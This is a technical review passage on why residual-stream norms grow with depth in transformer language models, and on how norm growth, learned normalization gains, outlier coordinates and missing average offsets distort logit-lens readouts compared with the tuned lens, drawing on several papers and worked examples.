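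The paper also fits a linear model to the changes between layers. The model's fastest-growing component grows by factors of 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291 per layer, which the paper presents as agreeing with the measured factors to within a few percent. The growth rates agree less closely. For Gemma-2-2B, the fitted rate is 10.7% per layer and the measured rate is 7.7%, which over 25 layers would multiply the norm by 12.7 and 6.4 respectively. Such a component also grows by a constant factor by definition, so a good fit would not show that the real curve is exponential.

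*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) makes the most dramatic claim of exponential growth, reporting that the mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. But that model has only 16 layers. The paper may count attention and MLP sublayers separately, which would mean growth of about 16% per sublayer, or the figures may belong to a larger model. In either case, a single jump would fit the two endpoints as well as exponential growth does.

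*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, found that the norm grew over five layers by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 8.8 in a Llama model and 3.7 in a Pythia model. At each of these layers, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large as those in Llama. An absolute norm is therefore a poor indicator of how far a state is from the end of its network.

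In Gupta and colleagues' million-token runs, the norm grew with depth in all seven models, and the growth was extreme in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. The norm also varied widely between tokens at the same layer, so the enlargement under the logit lens depends on the token as well as the layer, and an average curve gives only a typical value of $r$.

### Growth from adding vectors

When a layer adds an update $u$ to a state $h$, the squared norm changes as follows:

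$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \lVert u\rVert^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the norm grows unless the update points far enough against the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls this a geometric bias towards larger norms. In its experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that controls the norm. The bias explains why norms tend to rise but does not determine how fast they rise.

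*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) works out the simplest case, in which every layer writes an independent random vector of length 1. The middle term then averages zero, the squared norm after $L$ layers averages $L$, and the norm grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm would grow by a factor of 2.9 instead of 4.9, and its percentage growth per layer would shrink with depth. Independent additions of equal size therefore cannot explain the curve in GPT-2 XL.

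They then argue that a layer needs to write a vector about as long as the stream to influence it effectively, for example to overwrite it. This would push later layers to write longer vectors, and their 0.5-billion-parameter model did have larger norms at deeper layers. The square-root law no longer applies if the lengths grow. Independent additions can then produce exponential growth if their lengths stay proportional to the stream's. If every layer wrote an independent vector as long as the stream, the squared norm would double at each layer and the norm would grow by 41%. If the vectors were 30% as long as the stream, the norm would grow by about 4.5% per layer, as it does in GPT-2 XL.

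*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* derives exponential norm growth for updates that are roughly aligned with the stream, but its formula, $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+\lVert u\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2}$, applies to updates at right angles to the stream. The formula gives a constant growth factor only if the ratio $\lVert u\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ stays constant, which the paper assumes without explaining. Adding updates to the stream does not by itself keep that ratio constant.

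#### How much the sublayers must write

Heimersheim and Turner prove a lower limit on the sublayers' output. Let $a$ and $m$ be what the attention sublayer and the MLP of one layer write, and let $g$ be the factor by which the norm grows across that layer. Then

$$g - 1 \le \frac{\lVert a\rVert + \lVert m\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

By the triangle inequality, $\lVert h+a+m\rVert$ is at most $\lVert h\rVert + \lVert a\rVert + \lVert m\rVert$, and dividing by $\lVert h\rVert$ gives the result. For the stream to grow by 4.5%, the norms of the two outputs must add up to at least 4.5% of the stream's norm. Only this sum has to grow with the stream, so the output of one type of sublayer could stop growing, but its influence on the stream would then shrink. In GPT-2 XL, both outputs grew at about the same rate as the stream, although the attention output seemed to grow more slowly from about layer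 30.

The sublayers reach this lower limit only if they write exactly along the stream. Heimersheim and Turner compared the real growth with this case and with the opposite extreme, in which the outputs are uncorrelated with the stream. Uncorrelated outputs of the measured size would have produced far too little growth, and perfectly aligned ones far too much. The real outputs must therefore point partly along the stream, and their combined length must be well below the 30% that growth at right angles would require.

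An output 15% as long as the stream, at an angle of 77 degrees to it, would fit this description. It lengthens the stream by 4.5% and turns it by 8 degrees, about half as far as an output at right angles to the stream would turn it for the same growth. For a given norm curve, early states in GPT-2 XL should therefore keep more of their direction than they would if the additions were independent, which makes it somewhat less surprising that the logit lens works on them at all.

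### Tests of the cause in GPT-2 XL

Layer normalization gives the sublayers' input the same length at layer 10 as at layer 40, apart from the effects of gain and bias, yet their outputs grow with the residual stream. Heimersheim and Turner consider two explanations. Later layers may have larger weights or gains, which would build the growth into the model whatever the input. Or some property of the input that survives normalization, such as the number of features in it, may lead to longer outputs.

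The post's toy example of the second possibility uses two vectors of length 1, $x=\tfrac12(-1,1,-1,1)$ and $y=\tfrac12(-1,1,1,1)$. One neuron detects an alternating pattern, which both vectors have to some degree, and another detects a difference between the first and third coordinates, which only $y$ has. With weights of 100 and a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the outputs are about (1, 0.5) for $x$ and (1, 1) for $y$. (The post gives (1, 0) for $x$, but the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5.) The outputs have lengths of 1.12 and 1.41, although the inputs were equally long.

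Normalization limits how far this second mechanism can go. Because the input of a sublayer has a bounded length, its output cannot exceed some maximum length as long as its weights are fixed. If $K_l$ is this maximum for the two sublayers of layer $l$ together, then

$$\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert \le \lVert h_l\rVert + K_l$$

If $K_l$ is the same at every layer, the norm can grow at most linearly, so exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely unless the weights, gains or biases also grow with depth. A 4.9-fold increase over 36 layers could still occur with a constant $K_l$, so deciding between the two explanations for GPT-2 XL requires measurements.

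#### Attention weights

Each attention head has a matrix $W_{OV}$ that determines what the head writes, given the tokens it attends to. Heimersheim and Turner computed the Frobenius norm of this matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, for all 25 heads in every layer. This norm equals the root-mean-square length of the head's output for random inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The norms grew approximately exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the norm of the real attention output. The bias added to the attention output was negligible except in the final layers.

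The heads' norms were also close to the norm of the real attention output, but this is probably a coincidence. When the researchers passed a random vector through all 25 matrices and added the results, the sum was five times as long as the real output, as expected for 25 independent vectors of equal length, since $\sqrt{25}=5$. Only the shared growth rate is evidence about the cause. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that real heads may write less because they attend strongly to the first token, whose contribution may be small, or because random vectors are a poor model of the stream.

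#### Random inputs to the MLPs

They tested the MLPs more directly by feeding every layer random vectors normalized to mean 0 and variance 1, so that any growth in the output norm across layers had to come from the layers' own parameters. Between layers 30 and 43, the output norm grew at the same rate as that of the real MLP outputs. They considered this match unlikely to be chance, though a mismatch would have proved little because random vectors may differ from real states.

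The match covers only the last part of the range where the stream grew exponentially. Random vectors also produced much longer outputs than real states did. They activated about four times as many neurons, counting a neuron as active when the input to its activation function is positive. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, passes positive inputs almost unchanged and suppresses most negative ones, so more active neurons usually mean a longer output.

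The sizes of the MLP weights did not explain the growth in GPT-2 XL. No weight norm in its MLPs grew at the expected rate, although an earlier post that Heimersheim and Turner cite, *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, had found that the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth while those that read from it stay stable. The share of active neurons did grow exponentially, from layer 5 to about layer 20. It also rose for random inputs, so the rise is a property of the layers. An MLP can evidently write a longer vector by activating more neurons, without larger weights.

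These results favour the explanation that growth is built into the parameters, but they leave gaps. The rise in active neurons ends at about layer 20, and the random-input test reproduces the growth only from layer 30 onward. The authors do not explain why random and real states activate such different numbers of neurons, and they say they do not fully understand the mechanics. They conclude that the weights cause "a big chunk" of the growth, which is about as much as the tests support. TransformerLens, which they used, multiplies the learned gains into the neighbouring weights by default, so some of the growth they found in the weights may be growth in the gains.

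### Weight decay and the exponential bound

Weight decay should work against growing weights. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* studies this mathematically, starting with a pre-norm transformer trained without weight decay. The loss depends only on the final state, and nothing penalizes the size of the updates that produce it. The paper's theorem states that the optimal solution is unbounded, but the proof shows only that there are infinitely many optimal solutions, some with arbitrarily large updates, and not that training finds one of those.

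With weight decay, the paper proves the following:

$$\mathrm{MA}(X_D) \le \frac{(1+C(\lambda))^D}{\sqrt{nd}}\,\lVert X_0\rVert_F$$

Here $X_0$ holds the initial vectors of $n$ tokens with $d$ coordinates each, $\mathrm{MA}(X_D)$ is the mean absolute value of the coordinates after $D$ blocks, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weight decay strength $\lambda$.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not show that the norm grows exponentially. If $C$ were 0.1, the factor $(1+C)^D$ would be about 97 for a model with 48 blocks, but a model whose norm stayed flat, doubled or grew linearly would also satisfy the inequality.

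The proof shows where the bound becomes loose. For a simplified model with one attention head per layer and no MLPs, the norm of all the tokens' states together grows in layer $i$ by at most a factor of

$$1 + \sqrt{n}\;\lVert\gamma_i\rVert_\infty\,\lVert W_i\rVert_2\,\max_j \frac{1}{\lVert x_{i,j}\rVert}$$

where $W_i$ is the head's weight matrix, $\gamma_i$ contains the gains (of which the formula takes the largest) and $x_{i,j}$ is the state of token $j$. The length of the state is in the denominator. If the weights and gains stay the same size, this factor approaches 1 as the states grow longer. The last step of the proof replaces the varying factors with a single constant, $1+C$, and this loses the effect. A bound that kept it would be linear, like the one above for a constant $K_l$.

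The paper's measurements don't show that the bound is tight either. Hidden states in a GPT-2 XL trained with tuned weight decay grew more slowly than the bound allows, and the paper cites other work for examples of exponential growth. For Peri-LN models it proves a linear bound, which holds because normalizing a sublayer's output caps its length. Gemma 2 uses Peri-LN, which may be why Gemma-2-2B's residual-stream norm grew by a factor of only 1.5 in *Intrinsic Structure*.

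There is little evidence that weight decay shapes the norm curves of real models. Heimersheim and Turner note that norms grew across GPT-Neo and Meta's OPT models, which were trained with a weight decay of 0.1, and Pythia, which was trained with 0.01. The families differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak. If weight decay did apply to the growing parameters, the growth would have to improve predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

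However, Heimersheim and Turner later noted that training code often exempts normalization parameters from weight decay, so the gains could produce the growth without a penalty. Franke and colleagues also think the gains are the more likely source in their model, because regularization limits its weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) argues that weight decay discourages later layers from scaling their outputs to match the growing stream, and in Llama 3.1 70B the sublayer outputs seemed to grow more slowly than the stream. On this account, weight decay restrains the growth, so something else must cause it.

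### Overshadowing and cancelling

Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation is that training produces norm growth because a model may need to remove old information from the stream to make room for new information. To delete a vector $v$, a layer would have to write $-v$ at the right length, but its normalized input doesn't contain the stream's length. The layer can more easily write the new information at a larger scale, which makes the old information a smaller share of the total. If every layer did this, the norm would grow exponentially.

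The norm curve at position 0 gives some support for this. Heimersheim and Turner argue that this position and the padding positions cannot attend to others, so their states are always the same apart from the positional embedding. The model can therefore learn the stream's norm there in advance, and cancelling should be easy. The norm at these positions falls in later layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* adds that at ordinary positions a layer can match the stream's norm only on average, so it writes too much or too little whenever a token's norm is unusual.

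An imprecise cancellation can still be useful. Suppose a layer has learned to remove a feature of length 20 from streams of norm 100. If a token's stream has the same direction but a norm of 130, the feature has length 26, and 6 units remain after the layer writes its −20. The layer has removed 77% of the feature in one step. Overshadowing frees up space more slowly. When the norm grows 4.5% per layer, halving a feature's share takes about 16 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and reducing it by 77% takes about 33.

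Some models seem to cancel more than this explanation would suggest. The norm falls in the last layers of some EleutherAI models, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner. They suggest that a model may partly predict the size of the stream and so learn to delete. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write vectors that oppose the existing stream. Models can evidently cancel at ordinary positions, although this does not show how accurately they do it.

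No experiment in the post tests the explanation. A commenter pointed out that the measurements concern how the norm grows, while the overshadowing argument concerns why. The authors agreed and called their explanation for why it grows a guess. They added that a model could use dedicated circuits to amplify information that has to persist until much later layers.

Norms may grow even if growth brings little benefit. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the size of a pre-norm stream as "close to free in the forward direction", because each block responds mainly to the stream's direction, but notes that size matters for the gradients. If large norms do little harm, training could drift towards them for reasons unrelated to deleting information.

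### Rival explanations in the comments

One commenter compared the growth to vanishing and exploding gradients, in which training signals shrink or grow exponentially as they pass through many layers. He predicted that norms in post-norm transformers would shrink exponentially, but soon withdrew the prediction because the normalization constants set the norm of a post-norm stream. The authors replied that every layer's output in a pre-norm model goes directly into the stream, which should prevent vanishing gradients. The commenter agreed, but maintained that exponential behaviour is common in systems that apply similar steps repeatedly. He also conceded that two trajectories can move apart exponentially without the norm of either growing. The analogy therefore gives a reason to expect exponential curves in general, but does not predict the growth of residual-stream norms.

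Another proposal was based on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. The commenter took it to imply that training mainly changes the last layer and has weaker effects on earlier layers, so weights would increase with depth. He supported this with a simulated five-layer toy model. An author replied that the resulting values did not look exponential, and the commenter agreed but did not give up the general idea.

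A third commenter suspected that the falling norms in EleutherAI's models were an artefact of their unembedding, because Pythia uses a different tokenizer from GPT-2 and has more embedding parameters than its OPT counterparts. The norms fell only in the last two layers, next to the unembedding, which fits this explanation, but he would also have expected irregularities in the first layer and saw none. Comparing EleutherAI's models could help to test this, since GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer and Pythia does not.

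The remaining objection is that the stream grows first, and later layers learn larger weights to compensate. One of the authors replied that the larger weights cause the growth. The ceiling $K_l$ supports this reply over long stretches, because a stream that receives bounded updates cannot keep growing exponentially. The two processes could still reinforce each other. As the stream grew, training would favor longer vectors from later layers, and these would lengthen the stream further.

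The same commenter asked whether the growth would disappear if each layer multiplied the old stream by $1/1.045 \approx 0.957$ before adding its output. Mazaheri's construction partly answers this. With that multiplier, the norm could stay roughly flat between layers 5 and 41 without changing what GPT-2 XL computes, and its layers would not need to write ever longer vectors. Each layer would scale old content down directly, so it would fade by the same proportion as before without being overshadowed by larger outputs. The equivalence does not establish whether training would find this solution.

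## Learned gains, outlier coordinates and constant offsets

Dividing an early state by its size gives it the same length as a final state, but does not change how that length is spread over the coordinates or the average around which the states of different texts lie. Training fitted the final normalization and the unembedding to the last layer's spread and average, so an early readout can still be wrong when its scale is right.

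### Gains that change with depth

After the division, the final normalization multiplies each coordinate by its learned gain. If every gain in an RMSNorm model is too large for an early state by the same factor, this acts like a lower softmax temperature, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking. If some gains are further off than others, the ranking can change too.

If the normalized state is (1, 1), token A's unembedding row is (1, 0) and token B's is (0, 1), then gains of 1.0 and 1.2 put B ahead by 0.2 logits. Doubling both gains widens the lead to 0.4. Raising only the first gain, from 1.0 to 1.5, puts A ahead by 0.3.

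The model has no learned gain for decoding at layer 5, because it never decodes a state there. The closest substitutes are the gains of the normalizations inside the blocks. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examines these gains in 16 released models from nine families. In most of them, the gain vectors before the MLP grow and change direction steadily with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, the paper's main example, the gain vectors of successive layers trace an arc of about 143 degrees.

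The 143-degree figure comes from multidimensional scaling, which places each layer's gain vector as a point in a plane so that the distances between points match the distances between vectors as closely as possible. Two vectors whose entries are all positive can't be more than 90 degrees apart. So unless many of the gains are negative, 143 degrees measures the arc in the plane, and the angle between the first and last gain vectors must be smaller.

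Srivastava and Kanan also tracked the gains of individual coordinates across the layers of LLaMA-2 7B. About 99% of the 4,096 coordinates followed nearly the same rising curve, while the other 1%, roughly 40 coordinates, differed strongly. Some of these outliers had gains that rose with depth in the normalization before the MLP but fell in the one before attention, and others stayed near zero at every layer. The outliers cause the rotation, while the growth comes from the shared curve.

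If the final gain differed from the gains of early blocks in the same way, most of the mismatch would act like a change of temperature, and only about 1% of the coordinates could reorder the tokens. This step is an inference, because Srivastava and Kanan did not measure the final normalization in the released models. There are reasons to doubt it:

- The gains before the attention sublayers showed no clear pattern with depth in the pre-norm models.
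- Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B lacked a clear pattern before the MLP as well.
- The first and last layers often departed from the trend even in models that had one.

The final gain also differs in function because it scales the state for the unembedding rather than for another MLP. *LayerRoPE* discusses the final gain only in models that Srivastava and Kanan trained themselves. They did not apply weight decay to this gain, and the overall size of the output logits kept growing. In their 1.3-billion-parameter models, the logits became so large that 16-bit rounding destabilized training. In those runs, at least, the size of the final gain depended on the training recipe as well as on its position at the end of the network.

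*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives a reason not to ignore a mismatch in 1% of the coordinates, even though it moves the logits very little. Xu multiplied the final gain into the unembedding of ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, and sorted the directions of the normalized state by how strongly the combined matrix amplifies them. He then replaced each state's component in the weakest 5% of directions with its average over other texts.

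The logits moved less than after random changes of the same length, but the predicted distribution and the loss changed several times as much on average. The weakest directions account for a large share of the difference between the two most probable tokens, so a small shift there can swap them. The effect varied widely between texts, and the predicted distribution changed more than after random changes in only 47 to 68% of them, depending on the model. Xu altered only last-layer states, so he did not measure any error of the logit lens. But his result means that the total movement of the logits is a poor guide to whether a mismatch changes the top token.

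### Outlier coordinates in the denominator

The near-zero gains in LLaMA-2 7B probably belong to coordinates with unusually large values, although Srivastava and Kanan did not compare the gains with the coordinate values. Such outlier coordinates appear in two patterns.

Massive activations are extreme values that a few coordinates take on one or a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* repeats a definition from Sun and colleagues (2024), under which the value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Massive activations sit mostly on the first token or on delimiters, and they barely vary between texts. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so the absolute thresholds do not apply to them.

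Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, use the term residual sink for the other pattern, in which the same coordinate is large on almost every token. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 on the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens. Some models have only one of the two patterns. Qwen3-Next has no prominent massive activations (its largest value is 38.5), but its coordinate 1572 stands out on all tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS also has residual sinks without massive activations.

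#### One coordinate of 50

Suppose a state has 100 coordinates, of which 99 have size 1 with mixed signs and one has the value 50. Its root mean square is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{50^2 + 99 \cdot 1^2}{100}} \approx 5.1$$

If the large coordinate had size 1 like the rest, $s$ would be 1. The outlier therefore shrinks each of the other 99 coordinates, and their contributions to the logits, by a factor of 5.1. If these coordinates would put token A ahead of token B by 5 logits without the outlier, the outlier reduces that lead to 0.98 and the odds from 148:1 to 2.7:1.

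An outlier of a given size has a smaller effect in a wider model, but real outliers are also larger. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates of size 1, changing a single value to 1,000 would make layer normalization shrink the others almost 16-fold.

An outlier that acts only through the denominator changes the probabilities but not the ranking. If the final normalization has a bias, the outlier can also change the ranking, for the same reason that a bias can make own-scale and final-scale rankings differ. LayerNorm adds a smaller effect because it subtracts the mean. In the example, the value of 50 shifts the mean by about 0.5, so the subtraction shifts every other coordinate by the same amount.

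The outlier can also contribute to the logits directly, which can change the ranking under any normalization. After the division it still has a value of 9.8. If B's row exceeds A's by 0.2 in that coordinate and the gain there is 1, B gains 1.96 logits on A and overtakes it.

Whether this happens depends on the gain. In one model that Qiu and colleagues trained, most RMSNorm gains were close to 1, but the gain on the residual-sink coordinate fell as low as 0.004. They conclude that such a coordinate serves mainly to rescale the others. With a gain of 0.004, the outlier would add less than 0.01 logits to B, and A would stay ahead. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports less extreme gains on massive activations. In a model with 51 million parameters, the gain on the largest coordinate fell from about 1.0 to 0.69 during training, while the typical gain in that layer was about 1.25.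 With those numbers, A's lead from the ordinary coordinates would be 1.23 logits and the outlier would add 1.35 to B, so B would still end up slightly ahead.

Neither study examines the final normalization separately. If its gain suppresses outliers as strongly as the gains in Qiu and colleagues' model do, outliers should mostly flatten or sharpen early readouts. With only partial suppression, they can also cause the wrong token to rank first.

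Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on the normalized length that combines both effects. Let $q$ be the outlier's size as a fraction of the state's length, and let the gain on the outlier be at most $\delta$ times the largest gain $g_{\max}$. Then

$$\frac{\lVert\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\rVert}{\sqrt d} \le g_{\max}\sqrt{1-q^2+\delta^2q^2}$$

In the example, $q^2$ is 0.96 and $\delta = 0.004$, so the right-hand side is about $0.2\,g_{\max}$. The normalized state therefore has at most about a fifth of the length it could have without an outlier. This may be why the normalized vectors that Gupta and colleagues measured in GPT-Neo 1.3B had a mean length of 6.7 instead of 45. But uniformly small gains would produce the same figure, and they did not test either explanation.

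#### Where outliers arise in the network

Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier coordinates that dominate the covariance of the hidden states. They trained a decoder for each layer and tested it on other layers. Decoders moved from layers with the outliers to layers without them did worse than decoders moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that a decoder can come to depend on these coordinates.

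The logit lens applies a final normalization whose parameters were learned with the last layer's outliers present. Early layers may not have developed these outliers yet, and middle layers may have larger ones. These differences then change the normalization's denominator with depth, regardless of what the other coordinates contain.

The first position in GPT-2 XL may be such a case, since its norm climbs steeply in the early layers and falls towards the end. If outliers account for most of that norm, own-scale readouts there will look flat through the middle of the network and sharpen when late layers shrink the outliers. In the example, cutting the value of 50 to 1 would raise A's lead from 0.98 back to 5 logits in a single layer. On a plot of confidence against depth, a prediction would seem to form at that layer, although the other 99 coordinates had not changed.

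Studies disagree about whether learned gains create outliers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outliers first appear in the output of the first layer's normalization, and traced them to the learned gain. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) trained GPT-2 models with one shared gain instead of one per coordinate, and outliers still appeared in the hidden states. The first result concerns the normalized copy that a sublayer reads, and the second concerns the stream itself. This matters for decoding because an outlier in the stream enlarges the final normalization's denominator, while one made by the final gain cannot, since the gain acts after the division.

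Both kinds can affect the prediction. *BERT Busters* (2021) set the gain and bias of a few outlier coordinates to zero in the output LayerNorm of every BERT layer. This had an unexpectedly large effect, whereas disabling the matching weights in the embeddings and linear layers changed little. Because BERT is a post-norm model, zeroing these parameters removes the coordinates from the residual stream, a much harsher change than an ill-fitting final gain.

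#### How massive activations form in training

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* gives the most detailed account of how massive activations originate. It followed them through the training of its own 51-million-parameter model and through released checkpoints of Pythia. Which coordinates become massive depends largely on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their top three. In the run the paper tracked in detail, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

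The size of a massive activation then depends on a contest between the optimizer and weight decay. The paper models the optimizer's push on the weights that write to the coordinate as $c/m$, where $m$ is the activation's size and $c$ is a constant. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ pulls the weights back in proportion to $\lambda m$. Growth stops when the two are equal:

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

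Quadrupling the weight decay should therefore halve the peak. In a sweep of weight-decay settings, the peak scaled as $\lambda$ raised to a power between −0.51 and −0.57, close to the predicted −0.5. But the researchers chose the form $c/m$ because it fits this slope, so the agreement does not test the model. They got better evidence that weight decay matters by resuming training near the peak. The median activation kept rising without weight decay and fell with it.

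The optimizer also helps explain why large coordinates persist. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which amplifies small but steady gradients. Before this division, the gradient on the large coordinates in Pythia was of order $10^{-4}$, far below the weight decay of $10^{-2}$. After it, the resulting push exceeded the decay. This supports the suspicion in *From Attention to Activation* that the optimizer causes outliers, at least in explaining why they persist.

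Outliers consolidate late in training. In Pythia-410m, the top three coordinates' share of the affected token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. After normalization, the combined length of the other coordinates therefore fell from 67% to 10% of the total. Two checkpoints of the same model could thus give readouts of very different sharpness at that token, even if the pattern among its ordinary coordinates were the same. The paper could not explain why some early candidates survive and others collapse.

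Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need outliers by training variants of a model with 2 billion parameters. The standard version reached a peak activation of 6,000. Capping activations at 100 or less made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. Replacing the normalization layers with a function that treats each coordinate separately reduced the peak to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216.

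Another variant multiplied each coordinate by a learned number before the normalization. With other changes to attention already in place, this reduced the peak from 2,800 to 640 without harming the loss. The multipliers enlarged selected coordinates inside the normalization, so the outliers came from the parameters instead of the stream. A plot of residual-stream norms for such a model would miss much of what determines the normalization's denominator.

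These experiments suggest that models use outlier coordinates to control the size of the other coordinates. Deleting the outliers before decoding, to get a cleaner readout, also removes part of the scale the model uses.

### The missing average of later layers

An early state also lacks whatever the later layers add to every text. Let $u$ be the sum of the later writes, as before, and let $m_l$ be its average over many texts. The final state is then

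$$h_L = h_l + m_l + (u - m_l)$$

The last term depends on the text, while $m_l$ does not. The logit lens leaves out both. Belrose and colleagues point out that if the later layers write vectors whose average is far from zero, the network may come to rely on that average as a constant bias term. Across texts, early states then reach the final normalization centred on a different point from the one the decoder was trained on.

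LayerNorm subtracts the average of a single vector's coordinates, so it does not remove the constant offset, which is an average over many texts with a separate value for each coordinate.

A two-coordinate example shows the effect of a constant offset. Suppose two texts produce the early states (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the later layers add (0, 4) to both. Token A has the row (1, 0), token B has the row (0, 1), and all gains are 1. The logit lens ranks A first for the first text and B first for the second. The final states are (2, 5) and (1, 6), so the model ranks B first for both. For the first text, the normalized early state is (1.26, 0.63) and the normalized final state is (0.53, 1.31). Dividing the early state by the final state's size instead of its own would still leave A ahead. Adding (0, 4) before the normalization makes both early readouts match the final ones exactly, which is the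 idea behind the learned bias in the tuned lens.

The missing offset can therefore change the ranking of tokens as well as their probabilities. In an RMSNorm model, the offset contributes $W_U(g \odot m_l)/s(h_L)$ to the output logits. This vector favours the same tokens for every text, so leaving it out shifts every early readout away from those tokens. In LayerNorm models, the final bias can make the problem worse if training set it to cancel part of the offset, because the lens then applies that correction to a state that never had the offset.

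The evidence for this in real models is indirect. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's own average predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, although their lens kept the last transformer layer. Between the outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B, it was only 0.0068 bits. Errors that favoured different tokens on different texts would largely have averaged out, so the lens must favour the same tokens across texts.

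A missing offset would produce such a lean, but so could a poorly matched gain or own-scale decoding, which enlarges early logits. The lens works badly on the GPT-Neo family, so the figure may not be typical.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that very frequent tokens dominate early predictions. If the later layers' average contribution mainly raised the logits of common words, early readouts would underrate those words instead. The early layers may already raise the logits of common words, an effect that later layers then weaken, or the cause may lie elsewhere in the decoder.

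A residual sink is an outlier coordinate with a similar value on almost every token, so if later layers enlarge it, that growth is part of the constant offset $m_l$. An early state that lacks this growth has too small a denominator in the normalization. Its ordinary coordinates then receive too much weight, and early predictions look more confident than the same content would at the end of the network. Adding $m_l$ before normalization would restore both the denominator and the centre, so an improvement could come from either change.

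## Experiments that compare ways of decoding the same states

Changing only the decoder, while holding a real model and its hidden states fixed, can show how much harm the fitted gain and the missing average do. If a different decoder produces a sensible prediction from an early layer that previously decoded to nonsense, the information may have been in the state already, or the new decoder may have learned to supply it. Much of the disagreement about these methods is about the second possibility.

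### Failures of the plain lens

Most later comparisons start from the 2023 tuned-lens paper by Belrose and colleagues. The models it covers are now several generations old, and the largest has 20 billion parameters.

The plain logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several other model families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. This would be expected if the token's embedding still dominated the state and the model, like GPT-2, used the same matrix for input and output.

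Belrose and colleagues conclude from the lens's bias of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo-2.7B that the sequence of readouts cannot be treated as a belief the model updates layer by layer. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction an observer can predict, but anyone who knew which tokens the lens favoured could bet against it and win on average. The argument counts against describing the readouts as a rational agent's beliefs, though a network cut off at layer 5 need not behave like a rational agent.

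The extended lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in 2021 to rescue GPT-Neo, keeps the last transformer layer in the decoder:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f\big(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big)$$

Even this version gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a passage from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need."

Unlike the plain lens, the extended lens depends on the norm of the state. The last layer uses normalized copies of the stream, so the norm of the vector it adds depends little on the norm of its input. Suppose it normally adds a vector of norm 73 to a stream of norm 488, or 15% of the stream's norm. If it added a vector of the same norm to an early state of norm 100, that would be 73% of the state's norm. The last layer would then affect the readout far more than it affects the model's real output, and it would be responding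 to an unfamiliar input. Rescaling the early state to norm 488 beforehand would restore the usual proportion.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decodes states from Huginn, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, using a "coda lens" related to the extended lens. The coda lens normalizes each state, as Huginn itself does, then passes it through two further transformer blocks before the unembedding. Because of this normalization, the state's original length does not affect its size relative to what the blocks add.

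### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues changed the plain lens in two steps. The first step replaces the later layers' missing average with a learned vector $o_l$, which the decoder adds to every state of layer $l$:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_l + o_l)$$

The second step also multiplies the state by a learned $d \times d$ matrix $A_l$, because the directions in which states vary change with depth. The result is the tuned lens:

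$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(A_l h_l + o_l)$$

The researchers left the final normalization and the unembedding unchanged and trained one map per layer to minimize the KL divergence between its readout and the model's own output. They did not train on the true next token because the decoder could then learn things that the model had not. Each map started as the identity, which is equivalent to the plain lens, and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each.

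On 16.4 million held-out tokens, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity also varied less between separately trained models. For BLOOM 560M, the researchers tested both lenses with and without the last transformer layer, and the tuned lens did better in both cases. Learning a map and keeping the last layer are therefore separate improvements.

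In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also favoured particular tokens much less than the logit lens did. Training partly guarantees this, because an offset that makes common tokens too likely or too unlikely on average raises the loss.

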